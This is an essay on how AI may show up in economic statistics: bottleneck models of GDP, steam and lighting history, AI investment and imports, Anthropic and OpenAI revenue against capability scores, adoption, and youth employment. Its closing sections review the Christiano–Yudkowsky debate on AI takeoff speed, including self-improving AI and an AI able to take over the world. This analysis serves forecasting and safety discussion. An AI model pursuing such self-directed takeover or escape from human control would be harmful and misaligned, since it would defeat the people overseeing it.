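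GDP after / GDP before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the price of one task rises by 1 per cent relative to the others, firms use σ per cent less of it relative to them. The formula applies when σ is below 1, which means no amount of one task can fully replace another.

| σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
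|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which gives a gain of 18 per cent from unlimited cognitive work. That figure assumes that everyone else's work stays the same and that the people whom machines replace do nothing new. If they all moved to the remaining jobs, had enough equipment and did the work as well as the people already there, output could rise by up to another 50 per cent, for a total gain of about 78 per cent. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a different model, in which unlimited cognitive work raises GDP about fourfold if equipment and technology stay fixed. He therefore tracks AI's abilities separately from GDP.

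The gains also grow as machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures in which AI also speeds up research. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have in American business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, about twice the historical rate, and reaches nearly 10 per cent by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person.

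Critics think even the fast case is too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

The historical evidence can't settle this. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they admit was heroic. In their main estimate, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. A low σ is also more plausible for the next few years than for several decades, since firms can redesign their work around a bottleneck over time, as American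 factories did after electric motors arrived.

### Light, and other things that became cheap

Statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quantity, which is difficult when the product changes. Suppose a new lamp costs as much as the old one and uses as much electricity, but gives twice as much light. The price of light has halved, but an index that follows the prices of lamps and electricity shows no change.

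Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, estimated the price of light itself back to Babylonian times. A tallow candle gave less than 0.1 lumens of visible light per watt, while a compact fluorescent bulb of the early 1990s gave almost 70. He found that traditional price indexes had understated growth in the output of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800, or 3.6 to 3.9 per cent a year.

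Even this error has little effect on GDP if it is confined to light. If households spend 1 per cent of their income on lighting, it lowers measured growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year. Nordhaus suspects that similar errors for other products have led official figures to significantly understate the growth of real wages. But light is an extreme case, because few products have improved so much at a single measurable job.

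Free services are even harder for GDP to capture, because they have no price to adjust. GDP counts the advertising that pays for a search engine, but not the consumer surplus, which is the value people get from searching beyond what they pay. In 2016 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered American Facebook users money to give it up for a month, and some of them had to do so. Half would accept $48 or less. In a later, hypothetical survey, the median American wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year.

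People may exaggerate what a service does for them when asked. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, they reported being slightly happier and afterwards asked for less money to stay away. Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the slowdown in productivity growth since 2004 had cost the United States about $3 trillion a year by 2015. He found that most estimates of the unrecorded value of digital services were far too small to account for that loss.

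### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to British productivity. He multiplied the growth in steam horsepower per worker by the share of GDP that the engines earned, then added the savings from cheaper steam power. Between 1760 and 1800, horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year, but the engines earned only 0.1 per cent of GDP. This added 0.004 percentage points a year to growth, and the savings added about the same amount.

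| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The figures are percentage points added to yearly growth in output per worker. The first two rows together mean that by 1830, about sixty years after Watt's patent, steam had raised British output per worker by only about 1 per cent.

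Early steam engines were expensive to run, and water power remained a good alternative. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. High-pressure engines cut that to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century, after engineers learned to build stronger boilers. In a Lancashire cotton mill, a steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870. In 1830 Britain still got as much power from water as from steam. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

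Crafts's method doesn't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, and it omits indirect gains, such as those from factories clustering in cities. He thinks those indirect gains were probably small before 1850, since inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. They may have been larger afterwards, which would mean that steam's main effect on growth came even longer after its invention.

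### Losing an essential input

The bottleneck that limits the gains from higher productivity in one industry also increases the losses from lower productivity. In the house-building example, doubling the brickmakers' productivity raises output by 2.6 per cent, but halving it cuts output by 4.8 per cent. A tenfold increase raises output by 4.7 per cent, while a tenfold decrease cuts it by 31 per cent. If workers can't move into brickmaking quickly, halving the brickmakers' productivity halves the number of houses built.

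In the 1970s, drivers and factories had few substitutes for oil, so they kept buying much of what they had bought before at higher prices. According to Baqaee, world oil sales rose from 2 per cent of GDP in 1972 to almost 8 per cent in 1980. A further loss of the same size was therefore almost four times as damaging in 1980 as in 1972. Allowing for this almost tripled Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the oil shocks' cost to the world economy. Their 2017 draft raised the figure from 0.7 to 2.4 per cent of world GDP.

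Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms sooner, because someone who used AI to break into the financial system would need to damage only one link to do great harm.

### Buying computers before benefiting from them

An industry can also show up in GDP by spending heavily, whether or not it has become more productive. US GDP grew at a yearly rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment, which includes computers for AI, grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent.

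Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up all spending and then subtracting imports, because other countries produced them. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported computers, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $40 million. Axios reports that AI-related products made up 23 per cent of all US imports in 2025, up from 15 per cent.

Estimates of AI's contribution vary widely, mainly because economists treat these imports differently and disagree about which spending to count as AI.

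- Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, counted spending on software, computers, research and data centres. According to ColoradoBiz, they attributed about 39 per cent of growth in the first nine months of 2025 to it. Rubinton calls this probably the maximum, because not all of the spending was for AI.
- The bank TD Securities, quoted in TMGM's *US GDP*, estimated that AI lowered growth in the last quarter of 2025 by about 0.6 percentage points after imports, although AI investment had its strongest quarter so far.
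- Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, are economists at the Federal Reserve. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), they found that AI spending added about 0.73 points to growth of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points, a drag that the 0.73 seems to include already.
- The bank ING attributed 44 per cent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 to computers and software, or 36 per cent after subtracting net imports.

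TD's negative figure is hard to take literally. An imported computer can't lower GDP, because the accounts also count it as investment, consumption, stock or an export. Subtracting all computer imports from AI investment alone therefore understates AI's contribution if some of the machines went to ordinary offices or were held as stock. Ignoring imports overstates it, since many of the most expensive parts of a data centre come from abroad. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton calls AI investment's contribution large but its net effect more modest.

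These estimates also leave out spending by people who became richer from the AI boom. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites Bigot and Espic (2026), who attribute about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising wealth. Not all of that wealth came from AI, and a fall in share prices could reverse the effect.

This spending is not evidence that AI has made the economy more productive, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. Soto and colleagues expect measurable productivity gains only after investment and widespread adoption. Until then, the time firms spend reorganising their work could make productivity look lower than it is, as in the J-curve.

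## Do AI's test scores and its economic effects move together?

Customer spending on AI is better evidence of its usefulness than company spending on data centres. In 2026 the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic multiplied, while the best models' test scores kept rising at about the same pace as they had since 2024. Other measures of AI's effects, such as the share of firms using it, rose far more slowly than revenue.

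### A steady line on an arbitrary scale

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

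According to Globaia, a website that plots the index, only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, because the scale is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An index of this type assumes that a model's odds of solving a problem depend on the gap between its score *C* and the problem's difficulty *D*:

odds of success = exp(*a* × (*C* − *D*)),

where *a* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Gains of equal size therefore multiply the odds by the same factor. Suppose that 14 points, a year's progress, make the odds of finishing a certain job ten times better. A model 14 points short of the job's difficulty succeeds 9 per cent of the time, next year's model 50 per cent and the following year's 91 per cent. A straight line on the index can produce a surge in the work that AI can do.

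Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before comparing them with the index, because steady doubling then becomes a nearly straight line. Revenue also needs to be put on a log scale, so the relevant change is in its growth rate.

### Two companies' revenue

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The growth rates in Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) are enough to calculate its revenue for each quarter.

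| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.4 billion | – |
| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | About 110% |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 75% |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Growth slowed throughout 2025, nearly tripled at the start of 2026, and by the summer was back to its level of the previous winter, but the index did not change in a similar way.

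Companies and journalists more often quote a run rate, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion in January 2025 to over $5 billion that August, according to Banker's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025). It was $81 billion on 31 October 2026, $10 billion more than a month before, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

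OpenAI has not published accounts, so its figures come from leaks and its own statements. In September 2026 several news organisations put its revenue run rate near $70 billion. The actual figure was close to $50 billion, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reported the following month. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says investors had taken an estimate of $40 billion for August and added the 70 per cent growth OpenAI had reported to them. But the $40 billion already included an allowance for sales through cloud companies. Anthropic counts such sales and OpenAI does not, as Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* explains, so comparing the two run rates overstates Anthropic's lead.

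The corrected figures are consistent. OpenAI says its run rate grew by more than 70 per cent in the third quarter, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which implies a run rate of at most about $29 billion at the end of June. A run rate climbing from $29 billion to $50 billion would bring in just under $10 billion over three months, close to the $10 billion in revenue that OpenAI reported to investors, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

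OpenAI's growth was even more uneven than Anthropic's. The run rate rose by less than half in the first six months of 2026, by over 70 per cent in the next three, and then hardly at all. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

The two run rates add up to about $131 billion, or roughly 0.4 per cent of American GDP, and some of that money comes from abroad. Even growth this fast therefore barely shows in the national accounts.

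### Did coding tools cross a threshold?

Both companies' revenue surges came largely from programmers. Anthropic fully released Claude Code, its tool for having a model write, run and correct programs, in May 2025, and the tool's use grew more than tenfold within three months. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $14 billion to over $19 billion within weeks in early 2026, and Bloomberg's sources credited Claude Code with part of the rise, according to *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months* (Small, 2026). *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (Financial Express, 2026) attributes part of OpenAI's summer growth to its own coding tool, Codex.

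The timing fits a usability threshold. Anthropic's growth sped up just after it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, although OpenAI held the top index score for most of that winter. An index that averages over many subjects can easily miss a gain in one trade. But Opus 4.5 was also cheaper than its predecessor, at $5 rather than $15 per million input tokens. A lower price can also make a model worth using, and revenue figures alone can't separate that effect from the effect of better performance.

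Most of the added revenue seems to have come from existing customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Total revenue rose about thirteenfold over the same twelve months. If the retention figure covers all customers, existing ones account for about 70 per cent of current revenue. So the jump came mainly from customers using Claude more, as one would expect if it had gone from answering questions to doing whole jobs.

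A larger sales effort is another possible explanation. Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose 26-fold to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose 14-fold. But revenue growth may have caused some of the extra spending, since partnership costs could include the share that cloud companies keep when they resell Claude. The published half-year totals are too coarse to show whether the spending rose before the revenue did.

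A shortage of computing capacity probably held back sales in the spring. In April Anthropic signed up for several gigawatts of new chips to serve what it called extraordinary demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). But a shortage is a poor explanation for the slower summer. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that nine-month computing costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent. That implies spending of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than twice the quarterly average for the first half, yet revenue grew by only 47 per cent. Some of the money surely went on training new models instead of serving customers.

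In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames the slowdown on rival models, users' dislike of several Claude releases, limits connected with data retention and the time of year. He expected growth to pick up in the autumn. It did pick up in October, when the run rate rose 14 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent over August and September combined. But three months at October's pace would bring growth of 48 per cent, no better than the summer quarter as a whole.

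The most likely cause of the surge in early 2026 is that models crossed a threshold in programming, which a price cut had brought closer. This explains why growth changed pace so suddenly, why existing customers multiplied their spending, and why a second company's revenue surged in the same line of work a few months later. It doesn't explain why growth later slowed even though the models kept improving.

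### The firms that use it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. About 18 per cent said they did in November 2025, and about 22 per cent in July 2026. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the end of July 2026.

The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If firms' thresholds for adopting it follow a bell curve, that pace implies about twelve years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, compared with seven for plug-in cars in China. The survey gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, so the share of people who work with AI is higher. Four points is a small enough change for sampling error to matter, but the rise doesn't look like a jump.

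In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This measure doesn't capture gains that grow from small to large, and it relies on managers' own estimates of AI's effect. The productivity J-curve predicts a flat share while firms are still reorganising, but the share could also be flat because the tools weren't raising profits.

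### More code, slightly more software

AI's effects on output should appear first in programming, because programmers adopted the tools early and leave detailed public records of their work. According to a September 2026 article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

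The house-building model from the discussion of GDP gives a sense of how these numbers could fit together. Suppose writing code takes a share *x* of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Then

releases compared with before = 1 / (*x* / 2.8 + 1 − *x*).

This equals 1.3 when *x* is about 0.36. If a little over a third of the work is writing code and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users, then nearly tripling coding speed would produce the observed increase in releases. Since 180 per cent is the highest figure, the true share of coding could be larger. Some of the extra activity might also be code of little value, which would produce the same pattern.

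The missing downloads are harder to attribute to a bottleneck inside the firm. Users have limited time for new programs, so a 30 per cent increase in supply may mostly spread the same attention across more programs. AI might still have made each release cheaper to produce, which download counts don't measure.

Programmers' own impressions are an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment in early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but thought afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer ones, it had trouble finding developers willing to do half of their tasks without AI. Their reluctance ruined the measurement, but it is decent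 evidence that the tools had become useful to them.

### Young workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use payroll records to track employment in the American jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. In August 2025 they estimated that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in those jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. In an update a year later, they put the gap at 19 per cent. Older workers in the same occupations have done much better, and the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

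Economists dispute how much of the gap AI caused. It began to open in late 2022, when AI tools could do little of a young programmer's job. The same employers also faced sharply higher interest rates and a change in American tax law that made software development more expensive, and technology companies were shedding staff they had hired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compare workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of shocks that hit all of a firm's employees equally. But a firm that stops hiring for any reason hurts its youngest workers most.

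In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, they found average effects close to zero, even among heavy users. Their data end before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, and Danish employers may differ from American ones. If AI is causing the American gap, that gap should now be widening fastest in the occupations where agents improved most. A gain of six points in a year is consistent with that, but it could also be the earlier drift continuing.

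### AI that works on AI

The steepest figures are developers' own measurements of work in their laboratories. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and its share filing gives a figure above 90 per cent for September. These percentages don't measure the work of choosing what to build and checking the result. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 per cent in the year to September, so it still had plenty of work for people.

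Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude models did the rating, so there is reason for caution about the percentages themselves, though perhaps less about the increase.

Even at face value, 26 per cent gives only a modest acceleration. If that part of the work took no time at all and the rest went on as before, research would run

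1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. Doubling the pace would require AI to take over half of the work in this way. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of its own pace and did not find one, which is what this arithmetic would predict.

The index offers an outside check on the pace of progress. If the pace doubled, the index would rise by about 30 points a year. It detected a near-doubling in 2024, so it could detect another, but probably not within a few months, because six months at double speed would add about seven extra points and the margin of error on a single model's score is three to five points wide. Faster research inside a laboratory could also take a while to reach the public scores because developers hold some models back. In 2026, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before its release.

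### What jumped and what crept

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best index score | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) | Independent research group |
| Anthropic's run rate | About $9 billion (end of 2025) | $81 billion (October 2026) | Company filing and statement |
| OpenAI's run rate | Over $20 billion (end of 2025) | About $50 billion (November 2026) | Company statement and leak |
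| AI research that Claude leads at Anthropic | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Company's own rating |
| American firms using AI | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) | Government survey |
| Large firms scaling agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | Consultants' survey |
| Firms reporting any effect on profit | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) | Consultants' survey |
| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | 13% (2025) | 19% (2026) | Academic study of payrolls |

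The measures that jumped cover a few users who already had nearly everything they needed to benefit from AI. Programmers work on computers, keep their work in files a model can read, and can run tests to check the results. AI laboratories employ many programmers and can change their methods without asking anyone. The measures that rose slowly depend on thousands of firms with different work, rules and ideas of what counts as a mistake.

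The split may also arise because spending and developers' self-reports overstate AI's benefits. These changed the most, while the measures closest to actual benefit hardly moved, except in the payroll study, which can't isolate AI's effect. Firms can overspend for a year or two when they fear falling behind. But customers who could see their own results chose to spend nine times as much as the year before, and it would be odd if most of them were wrong. Managers may have learned that the tools help their programmers well before the gains showed up in profits.

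AI suppliers are already spending as though test scores and economic effects will rise together. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, almost all of it for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is 87 per cent of its October run rate. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and to triple its revenue to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If the index continues its trend, it will gain about 14 points in that time, but the record of the past two years suggests that this gain is almost no help in forecasting whether the revenue will arrive.

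## Which quantity do the sides in the AI takeoff debate expect to be continuous?

People who argue about an AI takeoff often have different quantities in mind. In 2026, AI companies' revenue surged while test scores kept climbing at their usual pace, so a forecast of continuous progress could have been right about test scores and wrong about revenue. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that people in this debate also confuse discontinuous progress with fast progress. For example, a quantity that doubles every week grows very fast but still continuously.

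*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate about how abrupt an AI takeoff would be, between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson expected a gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many inventors building on each other's work. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change.

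### A world economy that speeds up for years

Paul Christiano (2018), an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, predicted in *Takeoff speeds* that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled over a one-year interval. He called this a slow takeoff. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling it in one takes 100 per cent. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

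Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. He also argues that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would itself change the world enormously. If a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, a rival could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker system and made huge profits for six months. He thinks the history of technology supports this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

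Yudkowsky accepts the first step but rejects the second. He says chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but nowhere near a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness in science or industry, whereas AI developers will push hard for usefulness at every stage. Yudkowsky replies that this only shows that AI might develop differently, and that the human case still shows that a small change in design can open up a very wide range of abilities.

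Christiano's definition also has an awkward property. Suppose AI can replace people completely, so that

world output = human output + AI output.

The table assumes that human output grows by 3 per cent a year and that AI output multiplies by a fixed factor each year. It shows the four years before total output first doubles within a single year.

| AI output multiplies each year by | World output over those four years multiplies by | Christiano's label |
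|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.1 | Slow |
| 3 | 2.2 | Slow |
| 4 | 1.7 | Fast |
| 10 | 1.3 | Fast |

The label changes at about 3.2, although AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in every row. The idea comes from a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, which argues that AI could improve gradually and still leave GDP almost unchanged until shortly before it transforms the economy. The commenter, who appears to be Christiano, had raised his odds of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to 40–50 per cent, with most of that probability on cases close to the line between slow and fast.

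He expected AI to complement people and raise output early by making them more productive, which would slow the takeoff. Another commenter doubted this, because firms have a strong reason to replace a person whose slow step holds up everything else. Unlike the brickmakers in the house-building example, an office can escape its bottleneck if it can replace its last human step.

### An economy that barely notices

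Yudkowsky also expects world output to grow smoothly, because it is the sum of many things and improving one step in a chain of production hardly raises the total. But he thinks this smoothness will hide the approach of dangerous AI. He expects regulators and bureaucracies to block most of what weaker systems could do, so growth will stay ordinary until some system can act without anyone's permission. His examples in 2021 were vaccines, which researchers could design in a day but could not sell until much later, and a self-driving car that handles 99 per cent of situations but is almost worthless.

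He expects the jump in what AI can do to the world, and his model for it is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces *k* new ones on average, then

neutrons after *n* generations = starting number × *k*ⁿ.

After 10,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to practically none if *k* is 0.999 but grow to about 22 million if *k* is 1.001. A system that improves itself could be as sensitive to whether each improvement leads to slightly less or slightly more than one further improvement of the same size. Yudkowsky grants that a historian could always find predecessors afterwards and draw a smooth curve through them, but he objects that the curve would not have warned anyone.

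Christiano replies that a slow version of the feedback loop would come first. If an AI could take off in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and would have started the process first. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research, then doubles it again in six months, then again in three, and so on. All the later doublings would fit into one year, so even this gradual path leaves little time.

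The chain reaction comparison alone doesn't show which side is right. At a *k* of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 693 generations. If each generation stands for one round of AI improvement, doubling takes about 58 years when a round takes a month and about 29 days when it takes an hour. The pace also depends on how developers get *k* past 1. They could spend years raising it from 0.99 to 1.01, or a single new design could raise it from 0.9 to 1.1.

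### The Flyer, the bomb and the game of Go

On 14 September 2021 the two men met on the chat service Discord to work out where they disagreed, according to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*. Others joined over the following weeks. Much of the discussion was about which past technologies AI would resemble.

Christiano said that AI would be like computers, aeroplanes, cars or solar panels, and that Yudkowsky was treating it like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered that he could just as well have pointed to the Wright Flyer. Christiano replied that the Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and that this was closely related to how few people had been working on it.

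The history of flight supports Yudkowsky on technical performance and Christiano on economic impact. Yudkowsky is right that nobody before the Wright brothers had a machine that flew 80 per cent as well as the Flyer, because an aircraft whose wings give too little lift stays on the ground. Christiano is also right that more than thirty years passed after the Flyer before airlines had an aeroplane that could cover its costs from passenger fares alone.

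Christiano conceded more about the bomb, which he placed further towards Yudkowsky's end of the scale than almost any other technology. But the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of today's dollars, and he thought a few more years and a few more tens of billions would have brought a significant, though not absurd, improvement in destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky sarcastically suggested that with the right graph one could dismiss the bomb too. Cost estimates for the first bombs roughly allow this, since they show no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, but that measure leaves out the bomb's effect on a city.

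They had the same trouble with Go, the board game at which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in 5, or 11 years ahead of that trend. After allowing for faster computers and inflated ratings, his best guess was about 10 years ahead. He had first said 5 years, using a scale based on handicap stones, and Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen that scale afterwards to make the result look predictable.

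Christiano blamed neglect for most of the jump. Hardly anyone had spent much money on Go before DeepMind did, and he expected any economically important AI to attract far more investment and therefore produce fewer surprises.

### Does general intelligence need new physics?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought the others were paying too much attention to history. He argued that physical effects do not depend on human ideas of impact. Nuclear reactions determined how destructive the first atomic bomb was, and a list of unimpressive first steam engines and telescopes would not have helped anyone predict its power. In the same way, he argued, the effect of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, depends on how general intelligence works. General intelligence has already transformed the world once, through humans.

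Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, starts from the historical record and then adjusts for the details of each technology. If about 1 technology in 20 had a sudden large effect, he would start with a 5 per cent chance that AI will have one too. For nuclear weapons, the new physics behind them would have been a good reason to raise that estimate. He asks what the equivalent reason would be for AI if AGI turns out to be today's methods on a larger scale. By comparison, if ordinary bombs were gradually made bigger, nobody would expect anything special to happen when they first became big enough to destroy a football stadium.

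Bensinger's candidate is the human brain, which he compares to the Sun as it would have looked to someone thinking about explosives in 1800. Physicists later showed that the Sun could not be an ordinary fire, because burning could not have supplied so much energy for so long. But nobody has a similar proof that a brain can't be a scaled-up neural network of the present kind. Shah therefore has the stronger argument about what people know now, though this is little evidence about what AI researchers may still find.

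The 5 per cent starting point is uncertain. Nuño Sempere surveyed the histories of 50 technologies and found a plausible big discontinuity in 24 per cent of them. Shah thought that reasonable for the whole history of a field, but for the narrower question about AI he would go well below 5 per cent, before allowing for mistakes in his own reasoning. Whether a technology counts as a discontinuity also depends on the metric. Sempere listed the transistor as a possible big jump, but figures from Nordhaus show that computing power per dollar kept improving at practically the same rate around 1959, when engineers invented the type of transistor that chips now use.

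Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, raised another difficulty. He did not see how he could give Bensinger's kind of argument more than a 5 per cent chance without doing the same for every start-up with a plausible plan to revolutionise its industry.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, described the difference as one of timing. In his account, Yudkowsky thinks AI's equivalent of the Wright Flyer could still be to come, while Christiano thinks it was AlexNet in 2012 and that AI is now in a long period of development like the one between the first flight and airlines.

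Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new coding assistant, would quickly reach an annual income below $10 million and then double it every year, which would make at most $320 million by 2026. Rojas puts businesses' spending on AI coding tools in 2026 at $34 billion, about a hundred times as much, although that covers every company's tools. Yudkowsky's forecast held up because it ruled out so little. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if most programmers adopted it within two.

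Christiano and Yudkowsky did give probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put his at under 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's at at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky only slightly, since he had not called it likely either.

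### Abilities and effects, measured separately

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff, which lets each side state which quantity it means. His *Takeoff speeds report* measures capability takeoff as the time it takes for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate to rise from 20 to 100 per cent, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would find automation profitable and could adapt their work within a year if they made it a priority. He measures impact takeoff as the time world GDP growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 per cent a year.

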